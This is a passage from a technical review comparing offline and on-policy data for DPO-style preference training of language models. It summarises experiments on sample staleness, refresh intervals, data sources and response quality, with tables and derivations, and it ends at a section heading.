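When Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues plotted win rates against the fall in the chosen responses' likelihood, they found the same curve, with win rates rising as the likelihood fell up to a point and dropping beyond it. Neither the training loss nor the policy's accuracy in ranking the pairs showed when win rates had peaked. Within each model size, ranking accuracy had no visible relation to win rate.

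These models are small by current standards. Newer models have shown the same rise and fall, but the turning point varies. It came only after a few epochs in Barla and colleagues' 2026 experiments with Llama and Mistral, and it depended strongly on $\beta$ in Huang and colleagues' runs. Stopping after a quarter of an epoch is therefore not a general rule.

### How a run leaves its own samples

Even when a model writes all the responses in its training pairs, the identity above implies that any change in its output distribution makes those responses less likely on average. DPO keeps training on the old pairs long after they stop being useful. At $\beta = 0.1$, a pair's weight falls to 0.1 only when the gap between its two log-ratios reaches 22, by which point the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one have grown by a factor of 3.6 billion. The policy may have stopped generating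 the rejected response long before then, but training on the pair still changes parameters that affect other text.

In Song and colleagues' summarisation runs, one epoch of DPO moved the models far from the reference model. The KL divergence reached 45 for a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters and 69 for one with 2.8 billion. The guarantee for similar data becomes uninformative at 0.25, so it would be uninformative here even if the reference model had written all the pairs.

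In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, training moved probability from refusals to compliant answers, which most of the preference pairs did not contain. New samples from the changed policy would have included compliant answers, and the same judge would have marked them as worse than refusals.

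## Experiments that change only when the responses are sampled

To measure how much fresh samples help, an experiment must keep the loss, prompts, starting model and judge the same and change only when the model writes its responses. Comparing DPO with a reinforcement-learning algorithm doesn't isolate this effect, because the loss also changes.

### One loss, with old or new responses

Tang and colleagues ran such an experiment with a preference model in place of human judges. They started with four public datasets of human judgements: OpenAI's summaries, Anthropic's helpfulness conversations, Anthropic's harmlessness conversations, and side-by-side votes on chatbots from Chatbot Arena. They trained an 11-billion-parameter preference model on the human labels and relabelled every pair with it. From then on, they treated the model's preferences as the truth, as Gao and colleagues had done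 with their gold reward model.

The offline learner trained a policy directly on the relabelled pairs with the IPO loss. The online learner first fitted a smaller "proxy" preference model to the same pairs. At every step it then sampled two new responses from its policy, used the proxy to label which was preferred, and applied the same loss. The policy and the proxy had 770 million parameters each. Because the SFT model had trained on both the chosen and the rejected responses, the offline data were roughly what the policy would have generated at the start. Any gap between the two learners therefore comes mainly from changes to the policy during training, and much less from the offline responses having come from a different source.

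A higher learning rate or more training steps moves a policy farther from the SFT model, which makes final scores hard to compare. Tang and colleagues therefore plotted win rate against KL divergence from the SFT model to see which method gave better responses at the same divergence. The opponent in every comparison was a policy trained online against the 11-billion-parameter model itself.

The setup favoured offline training in two ways. The offline learner received the large model's labels directly, whereas the online learner received labels from a proxy that reproduced them imperfectly. The offline runs also covered several learning rates, penalty weights and training lengths, while the online runs used one fixed setting. Online training still generally had the higher win rate at a given KL divergence, and its peak win rate was higher on all four datasets. The difference was large for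 summaries and helpfulness and smaller for the other two.

Both learners drew on the same labels, so Tang and colleagues tested five possible explanations for this result: online data cover more responses, the offline responses are too poor, policies are worse than preference models at telling good responses from bad, the contrastive loss is the cause, or the policies are too small.

### The same pairs in a different order

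An online run trains on responses from thousands of successive policies, so wider coverage might explain its advantage over offline training. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved all 128,000 labelled pairs from an online run (32 pairs per step for 4,000 steps). A new policy that trains on these pairs in the original order repeats the online run, because it starts from the same parameters and receives the same batches. The training statistics of the two runs agreed to within about 0.1%, although small numerical differences grew towards the end.

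They then shuffled the saved pairs and trained on them again, keeping the prompts, responses and labels from the online run. Outside Chatbot Arena, the resulting policies were little better than those from ordinary offline training, so coverage alone does not explain the gap.

The order may matter because it determines which pairs the policy is trained on at each stage. In the original order, every batch comes from the current policy. After shuffling, the first updates include responses that the starting policy would hardly ever generate, and the last updates include responses that the trained policy no longer generates.

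The timing does not have to be exact, though. In an appendix, Tang and colleagues varied how much they shuffled the pairs. Light shuffling left the win rate at a given KL divergence about the same, and the win rate fell only when they mixed the pairs more thoroughly. The path of training was more sensitive to small changes than the quality of the policies was. When they tried to repeat an online run exactly, leaving out one or two batches made the learning curves diverge sharply.

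On Chatbot Arena, training on the shuffled pairs performed almost as well as online training, so having the right responses somewhere in the data seems to have been nearly sufficient there. But a team could not use this method to avoid online training, because it has to complete an online run to obtain the pairs.

Tang and colleagues also tested the role of the contrastive loss by dropping the rejected response from each pair and fine-tuning the policy on the better one, a method known as best-of-2. Fresh samples still beat the original offline data on two of the three datasets shown, with Chatbot Arena again the exception. But this time the shuffled pairs gave about the same results as online training over the range of KL divergence that the runs reached, so coverage does account for the gap with this loss. The order of the pairs seems to matter mainly when the loss also lowers the probability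 of rejected responses, as the gradient analysis would suggest.

### Accuracy and size as explanations

The proxy distinguished good responses from bad more accurately than the policies did. Its training accuracy was 70% to 90%, depending on the task, while offline policies peaked at about 70% when Tang and colleagues used their log-ratios to rank the pairs in the dataset. This difference does not explain the quality of the text, however. Online policies wrote better responses than offline policies even though they ranked slightly fewer than half of those pairs correctly. Among offline runs, accuracy had little relation to win rate, as Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues also found. No policy could rank pairs of its own samples reliably better than chance, which suggests that all of them were far from the theoretical optimum.

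The proxy's accuracy on new responses fell as the online policy moved away from the original data, and the online runs over-optimised too. In this setup, fresh sampling moves part of the response-shift problem from the policy to the preference model without removing its effects.

The test of model size used policies with 3 and 11 billion parameters and kept the same proxy. The gap between online training and training on the shuffled pairs narrowed considerably on two of three tasks, so the order of the data may matter less for larger models. The gap between online and ordinary offline training narrowed more slowly, and the results do not show whether it would close. The larger policies also trained with smaller batches and fewer steps, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of size.

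### Pairs from a stronger policy

Tang and colleagues tested whether offline training performs worse than online training because its responses are too poor. They took the policy from the end of online training, which had a high win rate, and used it to generate both responses to every prompt. The 11-billion-parameter model labelled the new pairs. A policy that started from the SFT model and trained on these pairs for 20,000 steps improved only slightly on the SFT model and performed far worse than the policy that had generated its data.

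They regard this as a failure of theory, since IPO's solution is supposed to improve on the sampler, and they suggest that a strong policy's samples cover too few of the possible responses. The theoretical promise is also weaker than it sounds. IPO maximises the chance of beating a response from the sampler $\mu$, minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the SFT model. The sampler itself scores $\tfrac12 - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{sft}})$ on this objective, and the optimal policy cannot score lower. Its chance of beating the sampler is therefore at least

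$$\tfrac12 - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{sft}}).$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, the value they use, this guarantee drops to zero when the sampler's divergence from the SFT model reaches 5. So even with perfect coverage, the theory does not ensure that the trained policy matches a sampler that is far from the SFT model.

Two further datasets combined responses from different stages of training, and the large model again labelled them. In the original data, each pair is roughly equivalent to two samples from the SFT model.

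| Who wrote the two responses | Result of offline training |
|---|---|
| SFT model and SFT model (approximately the original data) | Hard to beat |
| SFT model and the online policy after 800 steps | About as good, with the better of the two depending on the dataset |
| Online policy after 800 steps and after 4,000 steps | Clearly worse |
| Online policy after 4,000 steps, both | Barely better than the SFT model |

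The datasets with at least one response from the SFT model gave the best results. A larger contrast between the responses did not help when neither was close to the starting policy. The comparison is imperfect because the contrast may be greater in the second row than in the third, if the policy improved more in its first 800 steps than in the next 3,200. Still, the results agree with the shuffling experiments. Contrastive pairs are useful when they resemble what the policy currently writes, and the quality of the responses does not compensate for their coming from a distant policy.

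Tang and colleagues used T5 models, which were well behind the leading models even in 2024. They evaluated the models on training prompts, with a simulated judge whose labels may be more consistent than people's. These choices made the experiment controllable, but the gap may be larger or smaller for a modern chat model with human raters.

### Where the best responses lie

The experiments described so far do not show when a team needs fresh samples. In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024), Tajwar, Singh and colleagues found that this depends largely on how likely the best responses are under the starting model.

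The first experiments used an artificial task in which a response is a sequence of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100 and the reward is known exactly. The starting policy rarely produced the highest-scoring sequences in one version of the task and often produced them in the other. Every run used the same total number of samples, but the number the policy generated at a time varied. Small, frequent batches worked better in both versions, but old samples reduced performance far less when the best sequences were already common.

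They then gave language models rewards based on length. In one task, the shortest response was best, although the starting model seldom wrote very short ones. In another, the best length was the dataset average of 203 tokens. The main experiments used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), long the standard reinforcement-learning algorithm in RLHF, with a reward model trained on preference pairs. Each update used 64 responses, and the policy generated between 64 and 256 at a time. When it generated 256, the fourth update used responses from a policy three updates old.

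Even this slight staleness slowed learning when short responses were best. When average responses were best, it made almost no difference, and some runs with the freshest samples were unstable. In a third task, short responses were again best, but 95% of the training responses were artificially shortened, so the preference data no longer resembled the starting model's output. Fresh samples helped more here than in the first length task.

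On-policy DPO likewise learned faster and reached better solutions than offline DPO in the two tasks that favoured short responses, and all methods again performed similarly when responses of average length were best. These results agree with the coverage theory of Kim, Yun and colleagues, in which repeated sampling saves the most labels when the starting policy covers the optimal one poorly.

Length is one simple property, so these tasks cannot show how common each situation is in practice. Tajwar and colleagues also trained Pythia-1.4B on AlpacaFarm, a simulated benchmark of human preferences, where fresher samples gave higher rewards with two other algorithms. A team can get some idea of which situation it faces by drawing many responses per prompt from the starting model. If the responses the judge likes most turn up often, the model already writes good answers and training only has to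 make them more frequent. If they almost never appear, offline pairs from that model are unlikely to contain them.

Using old samples can also mean training on the same sample several times. With PPO, eight updates per sample worked about as well as one. With a method that fine-tunes on the best of several samples, two updates worked better than one, but many more hurt performance. Tajwar and colleagues attribute the difference to PPO's loss, which stops a sample from affecting training once the policy's probability for it has changed too much. Fine-tuning, in their account, keeps pulling the policy back towards the older version that produced the samples.

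### How often to refresh the data

The best evidence for a modern chat model comes from Lanchantin and colleagues, who trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO while varying the number of updates between refreshes. Their offline data came from the same model before training, so here too the samples started on-policy and became stale only because the policy changed.

Each pair contained a correct and an incorrect solution for mathematics, or the responses that the reward model scored highest and lowest for chat. The table gives accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems and scores on two chat benchmarks, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, each scored by two judges. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is an online reinforcement-learning method that compares each response with the average of a group.

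| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval, GPT-4 | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o | Arena-Hard, GPT-4 | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 32.0 | 21.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 39.4 | 38.3 | 38.2 |
| Refresh every 100 updates | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – | – | – |
| Refresh every 10 updates | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 61.1 | 59.4 | 43.0 |
| Refresh every 5 updates | – | – | 78.7 | 58.5 | 60.7 | 49.8 |
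| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 62.8 | 60.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 | 59.1 | 55.0 | 54.3 |

Two column headings in the paper's chat table are swapped, as a second table in the paper shows. Offline DPO's AlpacaEval win rate was therefore 39.4% with GPT-4o as judge, and its Arena-Hard score was 38.3% with the older GPT-4.

Offline DPO achieved about half of online DPO's improvement in mathematics. In chat, it achieved between a quarter and a half, depending on the benchmark and judge. Occasionally generating new responses recovered nearly all of the difference. In mathematics, doing so every 100 updates worked as well as doing so at every update, within the margin of error. The one clear exception was Arena-Hard with GPT-4o as judge, where generating new responses every 10 updates scored 7 points below online training.

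The chat comparison isolates the effect of sampling time better than the mathematics comparison, because all its DPO runs used the same learning rate, the same $\beta$ and a fixed reference model. In the mathematics experiments, Lanchantin and colleagues updated the reference model during semi-online and online training but kept it fixed offline. Updating the reference model lets the policy move farther from its starting point before the loss constrains it, so weaker regularisation may explain some of the gap in mathematics.

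The number of updates between refreshes is also a poor measure of staleness when training settings differ. An interval of 100 updates was harmless in mathematics but too unstable to use in chat, where $\beta$ was ten times smaller and the whole set of prompts lasted only 32 updates. Staleness presumably depends on how far the policy moves between refreshes, and a weak penalty or a high learning rate makes it move farther in the same number of updates.

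Sampling new responses during training also caused problems. When Lanchantin and colleagues kept the reference model fixed during online training on mathematics, responses could become so short that accuracy fell. The model's shorter solutions were initially more often correct, so the preference pairs favoured short responses, and the next samples were shorter still. In chat training, the reward model gave longer responses higher scores, and responses grew longer. Online training on chat alone also lowered accuracy on Math500 from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on new samples improves the policy on what the judge rewards for the training prompts, but other abilities can deteriorate.

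### Training on slightly old samples

Online training wastes time if the machines that update the model have to wait for new responses. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that a single long response can hold up a whole batch. Asynchronous training avoids the wait by generating responses with a slightly older copy of the model while the current one trains.

In *Asynchronous RLHF* (2024), Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues measured how much the age of the samples matters. They trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, using a larger reward model in place of human annotators, as in Tang and colleagues' design. The policy generated enough responses for $N$ updates, made those updates and then generated the next set. Every update used current samples at $N = 1$, while at $N = 64$ the samples were 31.5 updates old on average and the policy generated only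 four sets in the run of 256 updates.

With PPO, the win rate fell as $N$ grew, though two updates per set were about as good as one. All the runs lay on roughly the same curve of win rate against KL divergence, but those with older samples had not moved as far along it. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, offline training gave worse responses even at the same KL divergence. Moderately old samples may mostly slow training down, while having no new samples at all may also limit the quality it can reach. This reading is tentative because the two experiments used different losses.

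Online DPO was more robust to old samples than PPO and was the only method that still learned reasonably well at $N = 64$. Noukhovitch and colleagues suggest that this robustness comes from contrasting the two responses to each prompt. Having two responses was not enough on its own, because when they fine-tuned on the better of the two, performance fell as the samples aged.

This seems at odds with Tang and colleagues' finding that best-of-2 did as well on shuffled pairs as it did online, but the datasets differ. The shuffled pairs included responses from later, better policies, and imitating those improves a weaker policy. In Noukhovitch and colleagues' runs, old samples always came from earlier and usually worse policies, so imitating them held the model back.

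Training on old samples harmed larger policies less. With 410 million parameters, some runs with 16 or 32 updates per set of samples ended far from the best result. With 2.8 billion parameters, even the run with 64 updates per set came close to it. A larger reward model did not have this effect.

Training on samples that were one update old did not measurably reduce performance. For a chatbot based on Llama 3.1 8B, asynchronous and synchronous DPO both reached a win rate of 57.2% against human-written answers, and the asynchronous run took 38% less time. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a one-billion-parameter model scored 52.6% after 129 minutes of asynchronous training and 52.2% after 218 minutes of synchronous training.

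Making several updates on each set of samples, or training on the best and worst of four responses instead of two, reached the same win rate even sooner but with a higher KL divergence from the SFT model.

Later work has made older samples usable, mostly by changing the loss. *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* uses an off-policy objective that kept accuracy high as samples aged, on models of up to 7 billion parameters. The off-policy method in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) matched or beat GRPO on competition mathematics and programming. These results show that reinforcement learning does not require perfectly fresh samples. However, these experiments change the loss as well as the sampling, so they do not measure how much stale samples harm DPO.

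### Why these results say little about weighting

Fresh sampling matches the training responses to the policy's current output, which importance weighting is also meant to do. But it also adds responses missing from the old data, and new judgements. Better results with fresh samples are therefore not evidence that reweighting the old ones would capture any of the improvement.

None of these experiments compares weighted with unweighted DPO on the same fixed pairs. The shuffled pairs would have suited this comparison. They contain responses from every stage of training, so coverage is adequate, and weights that favour pairs close to the current policy would partly restore the original order. Weights would be less useful for pairs written entirely by the strong late policy. If that policy's KL divergence from the SFT model were 10, a typical response would be about 22,000 times less likely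 under the SFT model than under the late policy. A typical pair would then have a weight of about one in 500 million at the first update, so weighted training would begin by ignoring almost all the data.

PPO's loss multiplies each token's contribution by the ratio of the token's probability under the current policy to its probability under the sampling policy, and limits how far that ratio can influence an update. In Noukhovitch and colleagues' runs, PPO still handled old samples worse than unweighted DPO. The two methods differ in too many ways for this to be evidence against weighting, but it shows that a loss without weights can be fairly robust to old samples.

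Importance weights can even become the main problem. In *Stable Asynchrony* (2026), Huang, Zhang and colleagues found that when policy-gradient methods such as GRPO train on old samples, a few responses get very large weights and dominate each update. A collapse in the effective sample size reliably predicted the resulting noise. Their method, which includes lowering the learning rate when the effective sample size is low, kept training stable with samples up to 128 steps old.

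*Humanline* (2025), by Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, challenges the need for fresh samples more directly. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, online training gave win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times as high as offline training. The gap vanished when they trained on the same offline data but regularly replaced the reference model with a recent copy of the policy and limited the effect of tokens whose probability had changed greatly. This worked only if the starting model already gave the tokens in the data a high enough average probability. Part of the advantage of online training may therefore come from how the loss treats the data, at least when the responses are not too improbable under the model.

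## Experiments that change who wrote the responses

In the experiments on sampling time, the offline responses came from the starting model or a similar one, but much public preference data comes from unrelated models. Changing which model wrote the responses changes how far they lie from the policy, but it usually also changes their quality and how much the two responses in a pair differ. A difference in results is therefore evidence about response shift only if the experiment separates the effect of the shift from the effects of these other changes. Tang and colleagues found that pairs from a strong policy were poor training data for a weaker one. However, some models learn more from outside responses than from their own.

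### Two rounds of training in every order

*Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* has the fullest comparison. The researchers gave three models two rounds of DPO. Each round used either the model's own responses or those in UltraFeedback, and the runs covered all four possible sequences. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had already gone through RLHF, while Zephyr, a version of Mistral-7B, had only had supervised fine-tuning. Phi-2 was a pretrained model with 2.7 billion parameters, which the researchers fine-tuned themselves.

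For on-policy data, the current model wrote two responses to each prompt at the start of each round of about 480 updates. PairRM, a small preference model, labelled these pairs and relabelled UltraFeedback's, so the labels for both kinds of data came from the same source.

The table shows percentage win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, as judged by GPT-4 and statistically corrected for the advantage of longer answers.

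| First round | Second round | Llama-3 | Zephyr | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | – | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Own responses | – | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| UltraFeedback | – | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| Own responses | Own responses | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 |
| Own responses | UltraFeedback | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 |
| UltraFeedback | Own responses | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |

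Llama-3 always gained more from its own responses. A second round on UltraFeedback after a first one added only 0.1 points.

Zephyr, by contrast, initially gained more from UltraFeedback (12.7 points) than from its own responses (5.6). After a round on UltraFeedback, its own responses added 12.5 points, while more UltraFeedback added only 3.0. The order of the rounds therefore mattered. Training on UltraFeedback and then on Zephyr's own responses gave 33.3%, while the opposite order gave 22.2%.

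Phi-2 gained little from either kind of data and got slightly worse when trained on its own responses. A win rate of 5% on 805 prompts has a sampling error of roughly 0.8 points, so most of the differences in Phi-2's column could be noise.

Zephyr's answers were short at first. They more than doubled in length after the UltraFeedback round, but grew by only about half after a round on its own responses. The scores correct for length, so length alone does not explain the gain, but writing longer answers is one thing the model could hardly have learned from its own samples. Its slow start on those samples agrees with the coverage theory of Kim, Yun and colleagues.

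### Answers from a third model

The paper explains these results by dividing training into two stages. In the "preference injection" stage, the model has learned little about what the judge rewards and benefits most from diverse responses. In the later "preference fine-tuning" stage, it benefits most from high-quality responses. By this account, Llama-3 was in the later stage from the start, Phi-2 never reached it, and Zephyr entered it by training on UltraFeedback.

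To separate the effects of diversity and quality from the effect of who wrote the responses, the researchers had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two responses to every prompt and trained Zephyr on those pairs. The pairs are off-policy for Zephyr, but the responses are good. GPT-4 preferred a random Llama response to UltraFeedback's chosen response in 59% of comparisons, after adjusting for length.

| Who wrote Zephyr's pairs | Gain from the SFT model | Gain after a round on UltraFeedback |
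|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback's various models | 12.7 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 5.4 | 8.6 |
| Zephyr itself | 5.6 | 12.5 |

In the first round, Llama's pairs helped no more than Zephyr's own, although a better model wrote them. In both sets, a single model wrote both responses in each pair. The paper measures diversity within a pair, as the gap in log-probability between the chosen and the rejected response. This gap stayed near zero for Llama's pairs, as it did for on-policy pairs, and varied much more for UltraFeedback's. The first column suggests that diversity within a pair mattered more for the untrained Zephyr than quality or distance did.

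The second column appears to support on-policy data only after the correction for length. Zephyr's own pairs then beat Llama's by about four points, but the uncorrected win rates were 36.9% with Zephyr's pairs and 37.0% with Llama's.

### A test that counts the judge's preferences

A model's stage would be of little use if a team could learn it only by training on both kinds of data. The paper therefore proposes a test to run beforehand. It starts from an ideal distribution $\pi_G$, in which the judge's preferences determine how probable each response is:

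$$p^*(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(\log \pi_G(y_1\mid x) - \log \pi_G(y_2\mid x)\big).$$

The researchers test whether the policy or the source of the off-policy data is closer to $\pi_G$. They take one response from each and check which of the two ranks the responses as the judge does, assuming that each gives its own response the higher probability. They could check this assumption for the policies, and it held in 84% to 97% of comparisons.

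Under this assumption, the policy agrees with the judge exactly when the judge prefers the policy's response, so agreement can be measured by counting those preferences, without using the policy's probabilities. For 2,000 prompts, PairRM compares both of the policy's responses with both of UltraFeedback's, and the team trains on whichever source wins more often. This takes about 3% as much compute as an epoch of training.

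The test therefore measures which data the judge prefers, not how far the data is from the policy. A dataset that was much less probable under the policy but won equally often would get the same score. As the paper acknowledges, a model's stage also depends on the dataset and the judge, so the same model can be in different stages for different datasets or judges.

Llama-3's responses won 62% to 69% of comparisons, depending on its previous training, and Phi-2's won 23% to 25%. Zephyr's won 40% at first and 66% after a round of training on UltraFeedback. (The formula printed with these scores gives UltraFeedback's share instead, but only the policy's share fits the paper's conclusions.) With two other models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B, the test picked the better data for 14 of 15 starting points, though in four of those cases the two kinds of data differed by less than 0.6 points.

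The prediction failed for Zephyr after a round of training on its own responses. PairRM preferred Zephyr's new responses to UltraFeedback's 58% of the time, yet training on UltraFeedback added 8.5 points and training on the new responses added only 5.5. The paper attributes this to quality, because GPT-4 preferred the new responses to UltraFeedback's chosen ones in only 46% of comparisons. But GPT-4's comparisons were also harder to win than PairRM's, which included UltraFeedback's rejected responses as well as its chosen ones, so the two figures differ in more than the judge.

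Llama's pairs suggest a second weakness in the test. It would almost certainly have recommended them over Zephyr's own pairs, but the two gave equal gains. The researchers did not run the test on Llama's pairs, but Llama's answers beat UltraFeedback's chosen ones, and UltraFeedback's responses beat the untrained Zephyr's. The test also did not predict a collapse with SLiC, another preference loss. After Llama-3 had trained for a round on UltraFeedback, the test recommended Llama-3's own responses, but training on them cut the win rate from 28.9% to 12.7%.

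### The quality of the chosen response

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, varied the quality of the chosen and rejected responses separately. They started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an openly documented fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1. For each prompt, they collected five responses from various models and ranked them with a large reward model.

On UltraFeedback prompts, when the chosen response was always the best one, the AlpacaEval win rate stayed between 33.6% and 36.5% regardless of which of the other four was the rejected response. When the rejected response was always the worst one, the win rate rose steadily from 25.8% to 36.5% as the chosen response improved. The untrained model scored 12.7%. On a smaller set of prompts from Open Assistant 2, the win rate ranged from 19.2% to 20.9% when only the rejected response changed, and from 15.2% to 20.9% when only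 the chosen response changed.

Improving the chosen response also widens the quality gap between it and the rejected response, so Pan and colleagues built further datasets to separate the two effects. Improving the chosen responses while holding the gap nearly constant added 7.1 and 8.7 points. Widening the gap by making the rejected responses worse, with the chosen responses unchanged, added 0.8 and 1.4 points. Per unit of reward, improving the chosen response added 2.3 to 4.0 points, while widening the gap added 0.3 to 0.9.

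Their explanation comes from an exact solution. Let $\pi_c$ and $\pi_r$ be the distributions of the chosen and the rejected responses, and suppose that the two responses in a pair are independent. Given two responses, the odds that $y_1$ was the chosen one are then $\pi_c(y_1)\pi_r(y_2)$ to $\pi_c(y_2)\pi_r(y_1)$. A fully flexible policy can match these odds, which gives

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_c(y\mid x)}{\pi_r(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

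If $\beta = 1$ and the rejected responses come from the reference model, the formula gives $\pi_c$. Pan and colleagues infer that the chosen responses limit how good the model can become. At the usual values of $\beta$, however, the formula allows the trained policy to be better than the chosen responses. Suppose 60% of the chosen responses are good, as are 40% of the rejected ones and 40% of the reference model's. With $\beta = 1$, the trained policy writes good responses 60% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, the exponent is 10 and the share is 99.95%. A real network will not follow the formula that far, but DPO can clearly go beyond its chosen responses in the direction that separates them from the rejected ones.

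When the current policy generates the rejected responses and $\beta$ is small, DPO is, to a first approximation, supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses. Every pair then has a gradient weight of about one half, and the average gradient of the policy's log-probability over its own samples is exactly zero, so the push away from the rejected responses roughly cancels out. Experiments supported this. On UltraFeedback, this kind of online DPO reached 37.6% and fine-tuning on the same chosen responses reached 35.8%. On Open Assistant 2, the results were 19.0% and 18.7%. This finding does not apply to the online training of Lanchantin and colleagues, where the current policy generates both responses in each pair and a judge ranks them.

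Finally, Pan and colleagues mixed some on-policy data into the UltraFeedback pairs.

| Chosen responses in the dataset | No on-policy data | 10% on-policy | 20% on-policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| High quality | 34.5 | 39.4 | 39.2 |
| Low quality | 25.8 | 27.7 | 27.4 |

Adding a small share of on-policy data helped, and more so when the rest of the data was of high quality, but a larger share gave no further benefit. Scores on school mathematics also rose slightly, but with the high-quality data the score on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, fell by about two points. Pan and colleagues kept the share small because of warnings in earlier work, including the report on Tülu 3, that too much on-policy data can destabilise training. They therefore did no run on purely on-policy data, and the experiment cannot show at what share the benefit would end.

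### Borrowing the first few words

Outside responses may be better than the model's own but less probable under that model, so combining the two within each response might work better than using either alone. *InCo-DPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tried this. It first compared data from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a much larger model, with each policy's own responses. In both cases, a reward model picked the best and worst of five responses to form a pair.

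The larger model's pairs were clearly better for a Mistral-7B model with only supervised fine-tuning. For two models with more extensive post-training, the policy's own pairs were slightly better. Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 48.1% with its own responses and 46.9% with Qwen's, and Gemma-2-9B reached 68.4% with its own and 65.8% with Qwen's. The two-round experiment showed the same division between lightly and heavily trained models, with a different outside model and a different judge. The choice of outside model also mattered, since Gemma reached only 57.2% with pairs from Athene-70B.

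InCo-DPO takes the first few tokens of Qwen's answer and lets the policy write the rest. The idea is that a good opening tends to lead to a good answer. In one example, the model had refused to describe a specific event, but it told a story when given an opening that placed the event a few years ago.

Wang and colleagues used Zhou and colleagues' per-token score to measure consistency. The score is higher for text that is more probable under the policy. The table shows how Gemma's results changed as Qwen's share of the data grew.

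| Qwen's contribution | Average reward | Consistency | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.147 | 0.91 | 68.4 | 56.8 |
| The first four tokens | 0.150 | 0.90 | 71.9 | 60.8 |
| A full answer, which Gemma rewrote | 0.151 | 0.68 | 68.4 | 56.9 |
| A full answer, unchanged | 0.151 | 0.54 | 65.8 | 54.6 |

The last three rows come close to isolating response shift. Their average rewards are almost equal, and the results on both benchmarks fall as the responses become less probable under the policy. In the first two rows, consistency is nearly equal, and the dataset with better responses gives better results. However, there are only four datasets, and Wang and colleagues do not report how much the two responses in a pair differed in each.

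Most of the increase in reward came from the first ten tokens of the opening, while consistency kept falling with every further token. The best AlpacaEval scores came from openings of two to ten tokens. Part of the advantage over on-policy data may come from the settings. Wang and colleagues tuned the learning rate and opening length for their own method but used recommended settings for the on-policy runs. They also sampled at a lower temperature, and at equal temperature the advantage fell from 3.5 points to 2.2.

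### Six ways to prepare the same prompts

Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) introduced a new loss in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* and compared it with DPO and two other methods. Because they suspected that each method would favour different data, they tested every method on six versions of each dataset. The model trained on the dataset's own responses, on the best and worst of six responses it had written itself, or on a random pair of those six, in each case with or without initial supervised fine-tuning on the dataset's chosen responses.

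That paper uses these terms differently from this report. It calls responses from the model before training "off-policy", although they are on-policy at the first update, and it calls the dataset's original responses "offline".

The DPO runs used Tülu-3-8B-SFT and Mistral-7B-Instruct with two datasets. Magpie-Air contains answers from a model stronger than either of these, while UltraFeedback's answers are mostly worse than what the two models already write. The table shows the average reward on validation prompts. Each figure is the best from nine combinations of settings.

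| Training data for DPO | Tülu, Magpie-Air | Tülu, UltraFeedback | Mistral, Magpie-Air | Mistral, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.149 | 0.128 | 0.157 | 0.134 |
| Dataset's responses | 0.187 | 0.145 | 0.176 | 0.137 |
| Own, best against worst | 0.173 | 0.148 | 0.180 | 0.148 |
| Own, random pair | 0.177 | 0.147 | 0.179 | 0.144 |
| Fine-tuning, then dataset's responses | 0.191 | 0.144 | 0.187 | 0.140 |
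| Fine-tuning, then own, best against worst | 0.187 | 0.144 | 0.187 | 0.147 |
| Fine-tuning, then own, random pair | 0.187 | 0.143 | 0.186 | 0.144 |

With UltraFeedback, the models did better when trained on their own responses than on the dataset's. With Magpie-Air, Tülu learned more from the dataset's responses, while Mistral did slightly better on its own unless it had first been fine-tuned. Fine-tuning also helped Mistral when the pairs came from Mistral itself, which suggests that learning from good answers was useful in its own right, apart from any reduction in response shift from bringing the policy closer to the data. On UltraFeedback, where fine-tuning on the chosen answers made the models worse, the extra step brought little or no benefit.

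Training on the best and worst of six responses usually gave a higher plain reward than training on a random pair, with Tülu on Magpie-Air as the exception. This was expected, because the best-and-worst pair has more contrast and a better chosen response. After a correction for length, random pairs did better in all four comparisons on Magpie-Air and worse in all four on UltraFeedback. One possible reason is that picking extremes also selects strongly for any flaw in the reward model, such as a bias towards long answers. However, the differences are small, and Matrenok and colleagues did only one training run for each combination of settings.

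With their own loss on Magpie-Air, the better source also depended on the penalty for moving away from the reference model. The model's own samples gave the best results at $\beta = 0.1$, and the dataset's responses did at $\beta = 0.003$. A strong penalty keeps the policy close to text like its own samples, whereas a weak one lets it move towards the better answers in the dataset. A comparison of data sources at a single $\beta$ can therefore favour one source because of the value chosen.

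### Useful pairs from weaker models

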